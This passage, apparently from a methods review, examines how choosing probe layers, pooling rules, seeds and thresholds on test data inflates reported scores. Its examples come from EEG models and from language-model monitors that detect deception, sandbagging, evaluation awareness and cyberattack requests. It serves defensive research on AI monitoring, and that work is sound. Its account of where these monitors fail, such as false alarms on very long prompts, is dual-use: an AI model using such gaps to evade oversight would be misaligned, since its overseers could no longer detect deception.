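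The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one cell, where the model EEGPT classified recordings as coming from people with or without Alzheimer's disease. Its best stage had a test AUROC of about 0.83, but the stage chosen on validation data scored only about 0.64. Most penalties were much smaller. The median was 0.017, and the penalty was zero in the ten cells where the chosen stage also had the highest test score. The five largest penalties make up 60% of the total, and all come from the Alzheimer's dataset, APAVA.

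The averages per dataset are calculated from the penalties the study lists for each cell. In the last column, a reversal is a cell where the gap G is positive when the stage is chosen using test scores but below −0.01 when it is chosen using validation scores.

| Dataset | Test windows | Mean penalty | Largest penalty | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159, from four people | 0.075 | 0.191 | 5 of 12 |
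| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152, from two people | 0.016 | 0.042 | 2 of 12 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 2 of 12 |

The size of the test set explains part of the difference. Hai and Li give the exact variance of AUROC for a probe that guesses, with n₊ positive and n₋ negative test examples:

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

With equal classes, the standard error is 0.046 for 159 windows and 0.011 for 2,600. The mean penalty on Lee2019 is about one standard error, which is not unusual for the best of a dozen correlated scores. On APAVA it is 1.6 standard errors by this formula, but the true figure is higher because AUROC varies less when a probe does well. At an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error for 159 windows is nearer 0.025, which makes the mean penalty about three standard errors. Even with twelve independent and equally good stages, the best score would be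 only 1.6 standard errors too high.

The likely reason is that the 159 windows come from only four people, so they are not independent. Each recording is several minutes of one person's brain activity cut into five-second windows, and a stage that suits a person tends to suit all of that person's windows. The effective sample size for judging how well the probe works on new people is therefore closer to four. Choosing the stage by test score then favors whichever stage happens to suit those four people, and adding more windows from them would not help.

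### Nine reversed comparisons

In nine of the 36 cells, picking the stage by test score would have made an intermediate stage appear to beat the output, while picking it by validation score would have reversed that conclusion. For example, the gap for a model called LuMamba on APAVA was +0.006 with the stage chosen on test data and −0.139 with it chosen on validation data.

The count of nine needs some care because the gap under test selection can never be negative. The output is one of the candidate stages, so the highest test score is always at least as high as the output's score. Noise alone should therefore produce a small positive gap. In four of the nine cells the gap was below 0.01, and a careful reader would have given it little weight. In the other five it was between 0.02 and 0.11, large enough that a paper could present it as a finding.

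A negative gap under validation selection also shows only that selecting on validation data failed to find a stage better than the output. On APAVA, the model LaBraM had a stage that beat the output by 0.068 on test data, but validation selection picked one that was 0.113 worse than the output. The study calls the intermediate-layer advantage in such cells an artefact, though a better stage may still exist. The distinction hardly matters to someone who has to deploy a probe, because they can't use a good layer without a way to identify it in advance.

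When the stage was selected on validation data, an intermediate stage still led by more than 0.01 in 11 cells, so not every peak was due to chance. The largest gap was 0.202, for the paper's own model on Lee2019, where the damaged signal faded in the later stages.

Choosing the stage on validation data removes the selection bias, but the resulting score can still be noisy. In two runs on APAVA, the probe on the trained LUNA model scored 0.011 and 0.104 higher than the probe on a version with random weights. The gains differed because several stages had almost the same validation score and the runs picked different ones. With so little validation data, the score from a single selected stage is unbiased but imprecise, so the scores for all stages are more informative.

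### The same network with random weights

The study pairs every trained network with an untrained copy that has the same architecture but random weights. An untrained network still filters and mixes its input, and a linear probe can often use the result. If both networks' curves have the same peak, training did not produce it. In the cell with the largest gap, the study's own model on Lee2019, the gap was +0.202 with trained weights and +0.183 with random ones, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of it.

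When the model stage was chosen on validation data, random weights did at least as well as trained ones for three of six models at recognising sleep stages, three of six at recognising emotions, and two of five at recognising imagined movements within the same people. At detecting the brain's response to a rare stimulus, this was true of only one model in six. The simple frequency-band measure outperformed all six models at recognising emotions.

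The untrained twin is a single random draw, and another draw can score differently. Across 18 cells, the scores of two draws differed by 0.030 on average, and for LaBraM on APAVA they differed by 0.115. A gain of 0.02 over one twin is therefore weak evidence that training helped.

Picking the best test score for both networks would also have exaggerated the benefit of training, by 0.026 on average, even though both have the same number of stages. The penalties average 0.047 over the 18 trained cells and 0.021 over the 18 untrained ones.

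The authors still chose the stage with the best test score for the two datasets outside the 36 cells and for the probes they refitted after further training of the networks. They cite these results only as upper bounds. They also introduced the validation rule after seeing the first results, and they had developed their own model partly on Lee2019. For these reasons, they describe the study as exploratory. These problems probably have little effect on the 0.034 figure, because it compares two selection rules on identical scores and does not depend on which model does best.

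### Sweeps that lost almost nothing

Other studies have measured much less inflation. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied what information language models encode about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They probed 16 models on 11 tasks, each with about 800 examples, at 12 evenly spaced layers. They used three-fold cross-validation and kept all examples with the same query word in one fold, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing words from training.

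For each fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds, then compared its accuracy with the highest accuracy of any layer. The difference, averaged over models, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. Before running the experiment, they had committed to restating their earlier results if the difference exceeded 0.03 and grew with the depth of the model, but neither happened.

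In their procedure, the labels of the test fold have a small influence on the choice of layer. With folds A, B and C, the layer for test fold A depends on accuracies on B and C, but the probes that produced those accuracies were trained partly on A. The true optimism may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured one. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and give 0.019 as an indication of how much layer selection could change their results.

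These values roughly match the formula's predictions for equally good configurations. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 800 examples is 0.014. The best score among 12 layers would then be 0.023 too high if the scores were independent and 0.007 too high if their correlation were 0.9.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tests whether a model's activations help predict its next-token errors beyond what its confidence already predicts. The measure is a partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's error at each token, controlling for the model's confidence and the norm of the activation vector. In models where the signal exists, this correlation is usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

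Carmichael chose the layer in two stages. A first sweep with one random seed produced a shortlist of the four best layers in the first 80% of the network, plus the overall best if it was not among them. Carmichael then trained seven more probes at each shortlisted layer and reported the layer with the highest average. The top three layers' scores differed by less than 0.015 in every model, and by only 0.0006 in the language model Mistral 7B. With differences this small, the best layer could change with the protocol. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it was layer 8 in one protocol and layer 11 in another, with similar scores of 0.288 and 0.282.

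The top three of many noisy scores are always close together, so this flatness is weaker support than it seems for Carmichael's argument that choosing the layer adds only limited optimism. If 32 equally good layers had independent scores, the first and third would differ by about 0.7 standard errors on average, while the first would be 2.1 standard errors too high. A spread of 0.015 could therefore accompany an overestimate of about 0.045. Rerunning the probes with new random seeds doesn't settle the matter, because they are all still evaluated on the same text.

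A check on separate test data provides better evidence. For 12 models, the test score differed from the validation score by 4.3% on average, or about 0.01 for a typical score of 0.25. The test score was lower for nine of the models, as we would expect if the validation scores were slightly inflated, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236, which Carmichael attributes to the test run using three seeds instead of seven.

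Picking the best layer is a cautious choice for one of the study's main claims. Carmichael reports that some models have no usable signal at any layer, and selecting the highest of many scores makes this harder to show because that score tends to be too high. In two Llama models, the highest score was about 0.09, and no layer exceeded 0.12. The true values are probably lower still. The "best" layers in these models were the first two, layers 0 and 1, but this means little when scores barely vary across layers.

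### Why the losses differ so much

The number of layers doesn't explain why APAVA lost 0.075 while the spelling tasks lost at most 0.019. Acharya and colleagues compared 12 layers, and the EEG study compared 12 stages in the only model for which it gives the number. All three studies searched only over layers, fixing the pooling method and the penalty before each comparison. In any of them, searching the full grid of 960 configurations would make a lucky result more likely.

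Test size matters more. Carmichael counts every token as an example and trains the probes on between 270,000 and 1.8 million of them. The validation set of the text collection, WikiText-103, has more than 200,000 words. Tokens from the same article resemble each other, so the effective number of examples is smaller, but it is still far larger than in a test set of 159 windows from four people.

But the spelling tasks, with only 800 examples each, lost between 0.001 and 0.019, which is similar to the average of 0.011 on Lee2019 with its 2,600 test windows. The similarity of the layers in the spelling tasks probably made up for the smaller test sets. Carmichael describes the curves as smooth over the best 40 to 60% of the network's depth, so choosing a slightly wrong layer barely lowers the score. The EEG models are less uniform. The paper's own model applies filters, then a convolution (which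 summarises short stretches of the signal), then transformer layers. A change from one kind of stage to the next can add or destroy a lot of information, and choosing the wrong stage then lowers the score a lot.

Looking only at the highest point of a smooth curve can still be misleading. In the spelling study, the curve for a word's last letter has an early bump at about 10% of the network's depth, which is the same in small and large models, and a later rise that is much stronger in large ones. The highest point may lie on the early bump in a small model and on the late rise in a large one, in which case comparing their best-layer scores would compare two different signals. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis separately within the early and late layers, and found that only the late signal grew with model size.

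The amount of training data can also matter far more than the choice between good layers. In a small Qwen model, Carmichael's score was about 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per activation dimension, and 0.215 with 600. That increase is more than four times the largest difference among the top three layers of any model.

### Pooling activations and pooling scores

Suppose a text has T tokens with activations h₁ to h_T at the chosen layer. A researcher can either pool the activations into one vector and apply the probe to it, or apply the probe to every token to get the scores s_t = w·h_t + b and then pool the scores.

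For the last token and for the mean, the order makes no difference once w and b are fixed. The score of the average activation equals the average of the scores, because a linear probe only multiplies and adds:

w·(1/T Σ h_t) + b = 1/T Σ (w·h_t + b)

The order can still affect training. If every token is a separate training example with its text's label, the probe is fitted to classify each token correctly, including the many that carry no information about the label, whereas if each text is one example, only the average over its tokens has to be right.

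Max-pooling a probe's token scores can give a different result from max-pooling the activations and then scoring the pooled vector. Max-pooling activations takes the highest value in each dimension separately, so the resulting vector may not resemble any of the tokens. Suppose two tokens have activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a probe has weights (1, −1) and no constant. The token scores are 2 and −2, so the maximum score is 2, but the max-pooled activation is (2, 2), which has a score of 0. Max-pooling activations also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating all activations and the probe's weights together leaves every token score unchanged but alters the max-pooled vector. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the individual dimensions of an activation probably have no special meaning, and they found that max-pooling them works poorly.

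Softmax, rolling-window and attention pooling all work on scores. Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens get more weight. A temperature τ sets the strength of this weighting. As τ approaches zero the result approaches the maximum, and as τ grows it approaches the mean. Rolling-window pooling averages the scores over each run of k consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so k = 1 gives the maximum and k = T gives the mean. It is useful when the signal is expected to last for several tokens and a single high score is likely to be a fluke.

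Attention pooling learns two weight vectors, each the same length as an activation. The query q determines how much weight a token gets, and the value vector v determines what the token contributes to the score. If q equals v/τ, attention pooling is the same as softmax pooling. But q and v can point in different directions, so the probe can give a high weight to a token whose own score is low.

A made-up example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. A monitor for cyberattack requests scores the five words and the full stop of "Write malware for my novel." as 0.2, 3.0, −0.4, −0.6, −1.6 and −1.2, in that order. Scores above zero count as harmful. For attention pooling, assume that v gives these same scores and that q·h_t is 2 for "novel", 1 for "malware" and 0 for the other tokens.

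| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | −1.20 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ s_t | −0.10 |
| Maximum | highest s_t | 3.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ exp(s_u/τ) | 2.57 |
| Rolling window, k = 3 | highest average of k consecutive scores | 0.93 |
| Attention | Σ a_t (v·h_t), with a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_u) | −0.40 |

Three of the rules flag the request and three do not. They disagree because a language model reads from left to right, so its activation at "malware" cannot reflect the novel mentioned later, while its activation at the full stop can. Taking the maximum preserves the high score at "malware", the second word, whatever follows. Using the last token takes the whole sentence into account, but only if the model has carried the relevant information that far.

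Text length also affects the rules differently. If one token scores 3 and all others score −0.5, the mean is 0.08 for a text of 6 tokens and −0.44 for one of 60, so the mean can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. The maximum stays at 3 in both cases, but a long harmless text is more likely to get a high maximum by chance because it has more tokens.

### The better rule depends on the dataset

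The best pooling method depends on the dataset. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared probes on two small Gemma language models using two collections of classification datasets. Mean-pooled probes were generally more accurate than last-token probes on MOSAIC, which includes news topics, product reviews and intents behind banking questions. Last-token probes were generally more accurate on the other collection, which comes from a 2023 study called *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Researchers who tested only one collection would therefore have recommended the wrong default for the other.

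In their spelling study, Acharya and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between tasks on the same models. They read each word either at its last token or as the average over its tokens, and measured accuracy above what simple properties of the word, such as its length, could predict. The last token was better for the word's last letter (0.314 compared with 0.177), while the average was better for the first letter (0.508 compared with 0.434). We would expect this if each token mainly stores its own spelling. They then used the better method for each task, which meant choosing between two scores from the same data. The differences are large and averaged over 16 models, so luck can't have contributed much, and they report that their conclusions also hold with the other method.

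Attention pooling might seem to avoid the choice, because it contains the simpler rules as special cases. EleutherAI's version has several heads, each with its own query and value vectors, and adds a learned preference for earlier or later positions:

a_t ∝ exp(q·h_t + β·t)

If q and β are zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. If β is very large, only the last token counts. In theory, a fitted attention probe should therefore never do much worse than mean pooling or last-token pooling.

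On MOSAIC, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean-pooled probes, but those with a single head had mixed results. On the other collection, the results were noisy, and eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to either mean pooling or the last token, whichever suits the dataset. In the EEG study, which used frozen activations from the output stage of two models, a trained attention layer did worse than mean pooling in all six comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.069. The attention layer could represent the better solution but did not learn it from the available training data.

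Differences in training make such comparisons harder to interpret. EleutherAI fitted the simple probes with the L-BFGS optimiser and the attention probes with AdamW. When it also fitted mean-pooled probes with AdamW, they were less accurate, and the eight-head attention probes were then more accurate on every MOSAIC dataset instead of most of them. Someone who had tried only AdamW would have attributed part of the optimiser's effect to attention.

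EleutherAI chose the strength of the weight penalty from four values by cross-validation on the training data. The pooling rule should be chosen the same way. If a group fits both a mean-pooled and a last-token probe for each dataset and reports the one with the higher test accuracy, it has used the test data to choose the pooling rule, even if it tuned everything else properly. The two probes often differ more than probes on neighbouring layers do, so this choice can inflate the reported accuracy more than searching over another dozen layers would.

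### Sparse autoencoders and unequal pooling

Pooling can also determine which of two methods appears better. The clearest case is Kantamneni and colleagues' test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which re-express an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features. Many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so a probe on a few of them might need less data and generalise better than one on the raw activation.

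The study used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical, or whether an athlete played basketball. The test sets had at least 100 examples and 1,945 on average. In the main experiments, the probes read the last token's activations at layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Using one layer for all datasets greatly limits how much a lucky choice of layer can inflate the results, because the layer would have to score well by chance on many datasets at once.

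The comparison worked as follows:

1. For each dataset, fit five kinds of probe on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Try ten settings for each and keep the one with the best validation AUROC.
2. Do the same for probes on SAE features. These use the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differs most between the two classes in the training data.
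3. Pick the method with the best validation AUROC, once from the raw-activation probes alone and once with the SAE probes included.
4. Compare the test AUROCs of the two picks.

Kantamneni and colleagues call this the "quiver of arrows". It measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. With enough training data and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Selection on test data could not have produced this drop, because adding candidates can never lower the highest test score. Every new method would have appeared to do no harm, and usually to help.

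With few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUROC, and the study broke these ties in favor of the SAE probe. The SAE probes still brought no meaningful improvement at any training size.

The slight leak of test data in this study came from an earlier step, the choice of autoencoders. The many autoencoders available for layer 20 differed in their total number of features and in how many were active at once. Kantamneni and colleagues computed the average test AUROC of each over all the datasets. Autoencoders with more active features did better, and the total number of features hardly mattered, so the researchers kept three sizes and, for each size, used the autoencoder with the most active features. Averaging over so many datasets removes most of the effect of luck on this choice.

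Their result conflicted with a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that SAE probes slightly outperform ordinary ones on a dataset about bioweapons. Bricken's team had pooled both the SAE features and the raw activations by taking the maximum of each feature or dimension over all the tokens. This makes more sense for SAE features, where a high value means that a concept occurs somewhere in the text, than for the dimensions of a raw activation, so the ordinary probe was a weak baseline.

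Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on a random sample of 60 of their datasets. They counted how often an SAE probe beat the baselines under three arrangements:

| SAE probes read | Baselines read | SAE probes win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, maximum of each feature | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens, chosen on validation data | Last token or all tokens with attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

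Giving only the SAE probes access to all the tokens raised their win rate about ninefold, but more than half of the wins disappeared once the baselines had the same access. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison probably covers fewer than the 60 sampled datasets, and the drop from 9 wins to 4 could partly be chance. The direction is easy to explain, though, because some properties show up in the middle of a text and have faded by the last token, and any method with access to the middle tokens will detect them.

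The 19.6% reflects a different problem from selection optimism. The pooled SAE probes may really have been better than the last-token baselines, and if so, they would have stayed better on new data from the same source. But their advantage came largely from the pooling, so it would have been a mistake to credit it to the autoencoder. Validation data protects against picking a lucky configuration, but it can't correct a comparison in which only one method used the better pooling rule.

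Trying every pooling rule with every method makes the search larger. If the example group added nine pooling rules to its three (softmax pooling with three temperatures, rolling windows of three lengths, and attention with one, two or eight heads), its grid would grow from 960 to 3,840 configurations. Selecting on test data would then inflate the best score by 3.5 points instead of 3.1, assuming 200 test statements, equally good probes with a true accuracy of 75%, and a correlation of 0.9 between their scores. The inflation would grow more if the new rules disagree with the old ones as often as they do on the request about the novel, because the correlation would fall. If the group selects on validation data, it can add the new rules without biasing the test score, although 200 validation statements may be too few to tell which of the 3,840 configurations is best.

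## Choosing a probe when the test data come from elsewhere

When validation and test statements come from the same source, the validation score is a fair guide to the test score. Deception researchers rarely have such data. They can collect thousands of simple true and false statements, but they have few labelled examples of a model hiding an insider trade or failing a test on purpose, so they train probes on the simple statements and test them on the realistic lies. If they also use the simple statements to choose the layer and other settings, those choices may work poorly on the realistic lies. They could use realistic lies to choose the settings instead, but often the only ones they have are in the test sets.

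### Why validation data from the training source can mislead

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The separation weakened when the training data came from other datasets and largely disappeared when they came from a different task. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well, so the activations held the information, but in a different direction.

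Validation data from the training source can't show which configurations produce a direction that transfers. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, but *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found this pattern unreliable when the link between a text's origin and its label changes. Training runs that performed similarly on familiar data varied widely on unfamiliar data.

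*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, a rule that selected layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model. The probe on layer 4 was trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the instruction alone revealed the label. An early layer can probably already encode the instruction's wording, and a rule that breaks ties in favor of the earliest layer will then select it.

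The researchers replaced the two layers with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate dataset of role-played lies. Layer 22 was better than layer 4 on two of the five evaluations and worse on the other three. In one of those three, the correct answer always broke a formatting instruction, and the AUROC fell from 0.520 to 0.170. The later layer evidently carried a stronger signal, but part of that signal was about obeying instructions. Choosing the layer by test score would have led to different choices for different tests.

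### 2,000 deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, studied this kind of transfer on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probe on simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, inserted as the model's reply. Each fact appeared once after a prompt asking for honesty and once after a prompt asking for deception, and the probe learned to tell which prompt preceded the fact. They withheld the last five tokens of the reply from the probe so that it couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

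The test data are ten datasets of the model's own replies. In some of them it lies under pressure, for example as a company's spokesperson, and in another it deliberately does badly on a capability test. Probes trained directly on these datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a probe can easily separate the two kinds of reply when it is trained on labelled examples from the same dataset.

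The researchers wrote 57 pairs of prompts with the help of another language model. Sixteen pairs target particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment. Seven are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and 34 reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They then trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, training facts, layer and choice of tokens, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained:

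| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Training facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The layer's share is small partly because the sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31. Including the first few layers would probably have made it larger. The shares don't measure selection optimism, which shrinks when prompts differ a lot in quality.

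After this analysis, Natarajan and colleagues fixed everything except the prompt pair and compared three ways of choosing it.

| Probe | How they chose the prompt pair | Mean AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A generic pair from earlier work | 0.689 |
| Best average | Best on 50 held-out replies from each of three test datasets | 0.721 |
| Best per dataset | Highest test score on each dataset | 0.797 |

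They did not reuse the 150 held-out replies for testing, so 0.721 involves no selection on test data. They obtained 0.797 by selecting probes on the test data. For each dataset, they write, "we simply run all probes and report the best-performing one". They call this result a post-hoc oracle, but the paper's introduction and conclusion present the 0.108 gain over the baseline as the improvement from targeted prompts.

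Almost a third of that gain comes from one dataset, on which the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. A score of 0.374 means the baseline mostly ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the sign of its scores would have given 0.626, but knowing to do so would have required labelled replies.

The paper also stresses that on every dataset, at least one targeted probe beat the baseline. This is weak evidence because 16 probes were tried. If all 16 were exactly as good as the baseline, at least one would still beat it with probability 16/17 on a given dataset and (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%, on all ten.

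### How much of the last gain is luck

Choosing a probe separately for each dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.721 to 0.797. Some of this gain is selection optimism, and some would remain on new replies from the same datasets.

The dataset sizes give a rough upper limit on how much choosing the best probe inflates its score. Excluding the smallest dataset, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.04 on a typical dataset in the study. The best of 16 equally good probes would then score about 0.07 too high if their scores were independent, and about 0.02 too high if the scores had a correlation of 0.9. Luck alone could therefore explain nearly all of the 0.076, but only if the probes were equally good and their scores were independent.

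A split-half test shows that the 16 probes were not equally good. Natarajan and colleagues randomly split each dataset in two, picked the best probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other, repeating this with ten random seeds. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%, against 19%. The rank correlation between the two halves averaged 0.69.

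This correlation allows a better estimate of the optimism. Scores from a whole dataset vary less by chance than scores from half of it. If halves correlate at 0.69, the standard correction gives 2 × 0.69 / (1 + 0.69), or 0.82, for the whole. Luck would then account for about 18% of the variance between the probes' test scores. In the model with unequal configurations, this multiplies the optimism by √0.18, or 0.43, reducing it to between 0.01 and 0.03. On that estimate, more than half of the 0.076 is real.

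The estimate is rough, partly because the datasets differ so much. On one where the model follows an instruction to deceive, the same probe scored highest with all ten seeds, and the rank correlation was 0.99. On another, where the model repeats an earlier lie, the correlation was only 0.20, and the best probe's AUROC was 0.727, against 0.565 for the baseline. Some of that gain may well be real, because many of the targeted probes could be better than the baseline, but we can't tell from the data which one to use.

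The smallest dataset, AI Liar, may have too few replies left for testing. The paper lists 54 replies for it and holds out 50. If the 54 include the 50, only two honest and two deceptive replies remain for testing, and the best of 16 probes could easily reach an AUROC of 1 by chance. Each 0.1 that chance adds to the AUROC on this dataset raises the mean across datasets by 0.01.

Natarajan and colleagues report how the split-half winners ranked on the other half, but not their AUROC there, which would have largely settled how much of the gain was real. If it averaged about 0.79, nearly all of the gain would be real, and if it averaged about 0.72, nearly all of it would be luck. Ranks can't replace AUROC here, because a probe that loses first place to a nearly identical one has almost the same AUROC. Six of the 16 probes produced scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

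### Real gains and specialisation

Even if the gain isn't luck, it may not come from matching the probe to the type of deception. The 0.721 probe may have been a poor choice. With 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.08, and the three datasets that supplied the replies may not resemble the other seven. A better single probe might have reduced the gap without any specialisation. The paper also describes the 0.721 probe as chosen "without using taxonomy", so the two results may come from different sets of candidate probes.

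The synthetic datasets test specialisation more directly. Natarajan and colleagues had a language model generate one dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, with wording that differed from the training prompts. Each dataset's type determined its matching probe in advance, so the probe was not chosen by its score. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and beat the baseline for 12.

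This is good evidence for some specialisation, but it doesn't justify the paper's statement that the 0.797 is achievable without looking at the test scores. The matching probe ranked outside the top three for half of the types. Many probes did well on the datasets for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent. The synthetic data also resemble the training data, in that the model is prompted to deceive in a particular way. A closer test would assign one of the 16 probes to each of the ten realistic datasets from its description alone and report the mean AUROC.

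*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that choosing a probe using data from the target source can bring large real gains. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds. They reduced the activations to their 100 main directions of variation, then added these directions to the probe one at a time, each time taking the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data.

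Yoo and Skapars made this choice on four fifths of the target data, scored the probe on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports that conceal insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. The scored examples weren't used to make the choice, so selection optimism doesn't explain these gains of 0.22 and 0.23. They still call the result an upper bound on transfer, because someone facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have labelled examples of it.

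### Seeds and architectures in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of their probes for detecting cyberattack requests and kept the copy with the lowest validation loss. They deliberately chose validation data that differed from the test data. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The harmless validation prompts are unrelated to coding, while the ordinary harmless test prompts are all about coding. Very long prompts appear only in the test data.

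Averaged over the ten kinds of probe in their table, the weighted test error was 0.049 for the median copy, 0.041 for the copy with the lowest loss on such validation data, and 0.028 for the copy with the lowest test error. Choosing by validation loss therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that choosing by test error would have shown. For one kind of probe, the copy with the lowest validation loss was slightly worse than the median. The remaining difference of 0.014 between the copies chosen by validation loss and by test error is an oracle gap, which can differ from the selection optimism.

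Kramár and colleagues ran a second experiment with Gemma 2 9B and 12 public classification datasets. Choosing the seed with the best test score raised AUROC by an average of 0.011 over the median seed. Switching from a linear probe to an attention probe, each with its median seed, raised AUROC by 0.109, from 0.824 to 0.933. They conclude that practitioners should work on the architecture before spending much effort on seeds.

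The tenfold difference exaggerates the advantage of complex probes. The linear probe did badly because the researchers had tuned their training set-up for much larger probes. In their summary of the public datasets, its median AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression fitted by Kantamneni and colleagues. The best new architectures beat that logistic regression by only about 0.03, which is about three times the effect of seeds.

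Choosing an architecture can reintroduce selection on test data. Kramár and colleagues chose one design for their further experiments after comparing test errors. They passed over the design with the lowest error, which had much wider error bars. The one they chose was clearly better than the older linear probes, but the test results don't show whether it is better or worse than the other leading designs.

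### Thresholds tuned on test data

A detector also needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on the validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They used the same threshold on the test data.

Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates accuracy because the threshold, like any other setting, can fit chance patterns in the sample. Suppose a probe gives random scores to 100 true and 100 false statements. As the threshold moves down through the 200 scores, the accuracy varies around 50%, and the highest accuracy averages about 54%. The AUROC still averages 0.5 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Choosing the layer or pooling method on the test data can still inflate AUROC, though, because those choices change the order of the scores.

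Tuning the threshold on the test data usually inflates accuracy less for a good probe, because only thresholds near the best one could be selected. The inflation can be much larger when the validation and test data come from different sources. One probe in the Gemini study, with its threshold set on short prompts, raised false alarms on 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones. Tuning the threshold on the long prompts would have hidden this failure, but an operator with only short validation prompts would have encountered it in use.

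The researchers made one exception, for combinations in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. For these, they swept the thresholds and plotted the results on test data. They argue that this is harmless because there is only one parameter to sweep. Using test data this way probably makes little difference to the shape of the curve, but the lowest point is still the best of many test scores.

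### Six probes out of 480

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. They built difference-of-means probes from six sets of contrasting examples at each of 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 480 in all. For each set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, where the task is to tell whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment.

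The paper also reports the AUROCs of the six chosen probes on this same dataset. They range from 0.642 to 0.829, and each is the best of 80 scores. The threshold for the later experiments and the training examples for some of the probes also come from this dataset. The paper lists 400 entries for validation and 280 for training, and describes the 280 as a 70% portion. Since 280 is 70% of 400, the training entries may be among the 400 validation entries. If so, the score of 0.829, which belongs to a probe trained on this dataset, was computed partly on examples used to train that probe.

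The probe that Nguyen and colleagues used for most of their later work doesn't have that second problem. It was trained on 203 separate questions about whether the model is being evaluated, and it scored 0.816. With 400 prompts divided evenly between the classes, the standard error of that score is about 0.02. If 80 layers were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 0.05 too high if their scores were independent and 0.016 too high at a correlation of 0.9.

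The paper compares the score of 0.816 with 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The random probes were tested only on the layer already chosen, so they didn't get 80 tries. The best of 80 independent guessers would average about 0.57, and a random direction could score higher by picking up some incidental difference between the prompts. The inflation is probably too small to explain a lead of more than 0.2, but it is large enough to cast doubt on the order of the best probes, which scored 0.829, 0.816, 0.795 and 0.794.

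Nguyen and colleagues did not use the other validation datasets to choose the layers. These datasets include school mathematics problems, which represent tests, and real user conversations, which represent deployment. Each contains only one class, so AUROC can't be calculated on it alone, and the accuracy depends on the threshold. The paper gives results both with and without the Situational Awareness Dataset, and the results without it are the better guide to how well the probes transfer.

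### Ways to choose without the test sets

The simplest remedy is to fix the choices before looking at any target data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did this by choosing the layer on its training data. Such a choice can't inflate the scores on other sources, but it can still be a poor one. The study took the earliest layer with the top cross-validated score, much the same rule that led to layers 4 and 5 in the lie-detector study.

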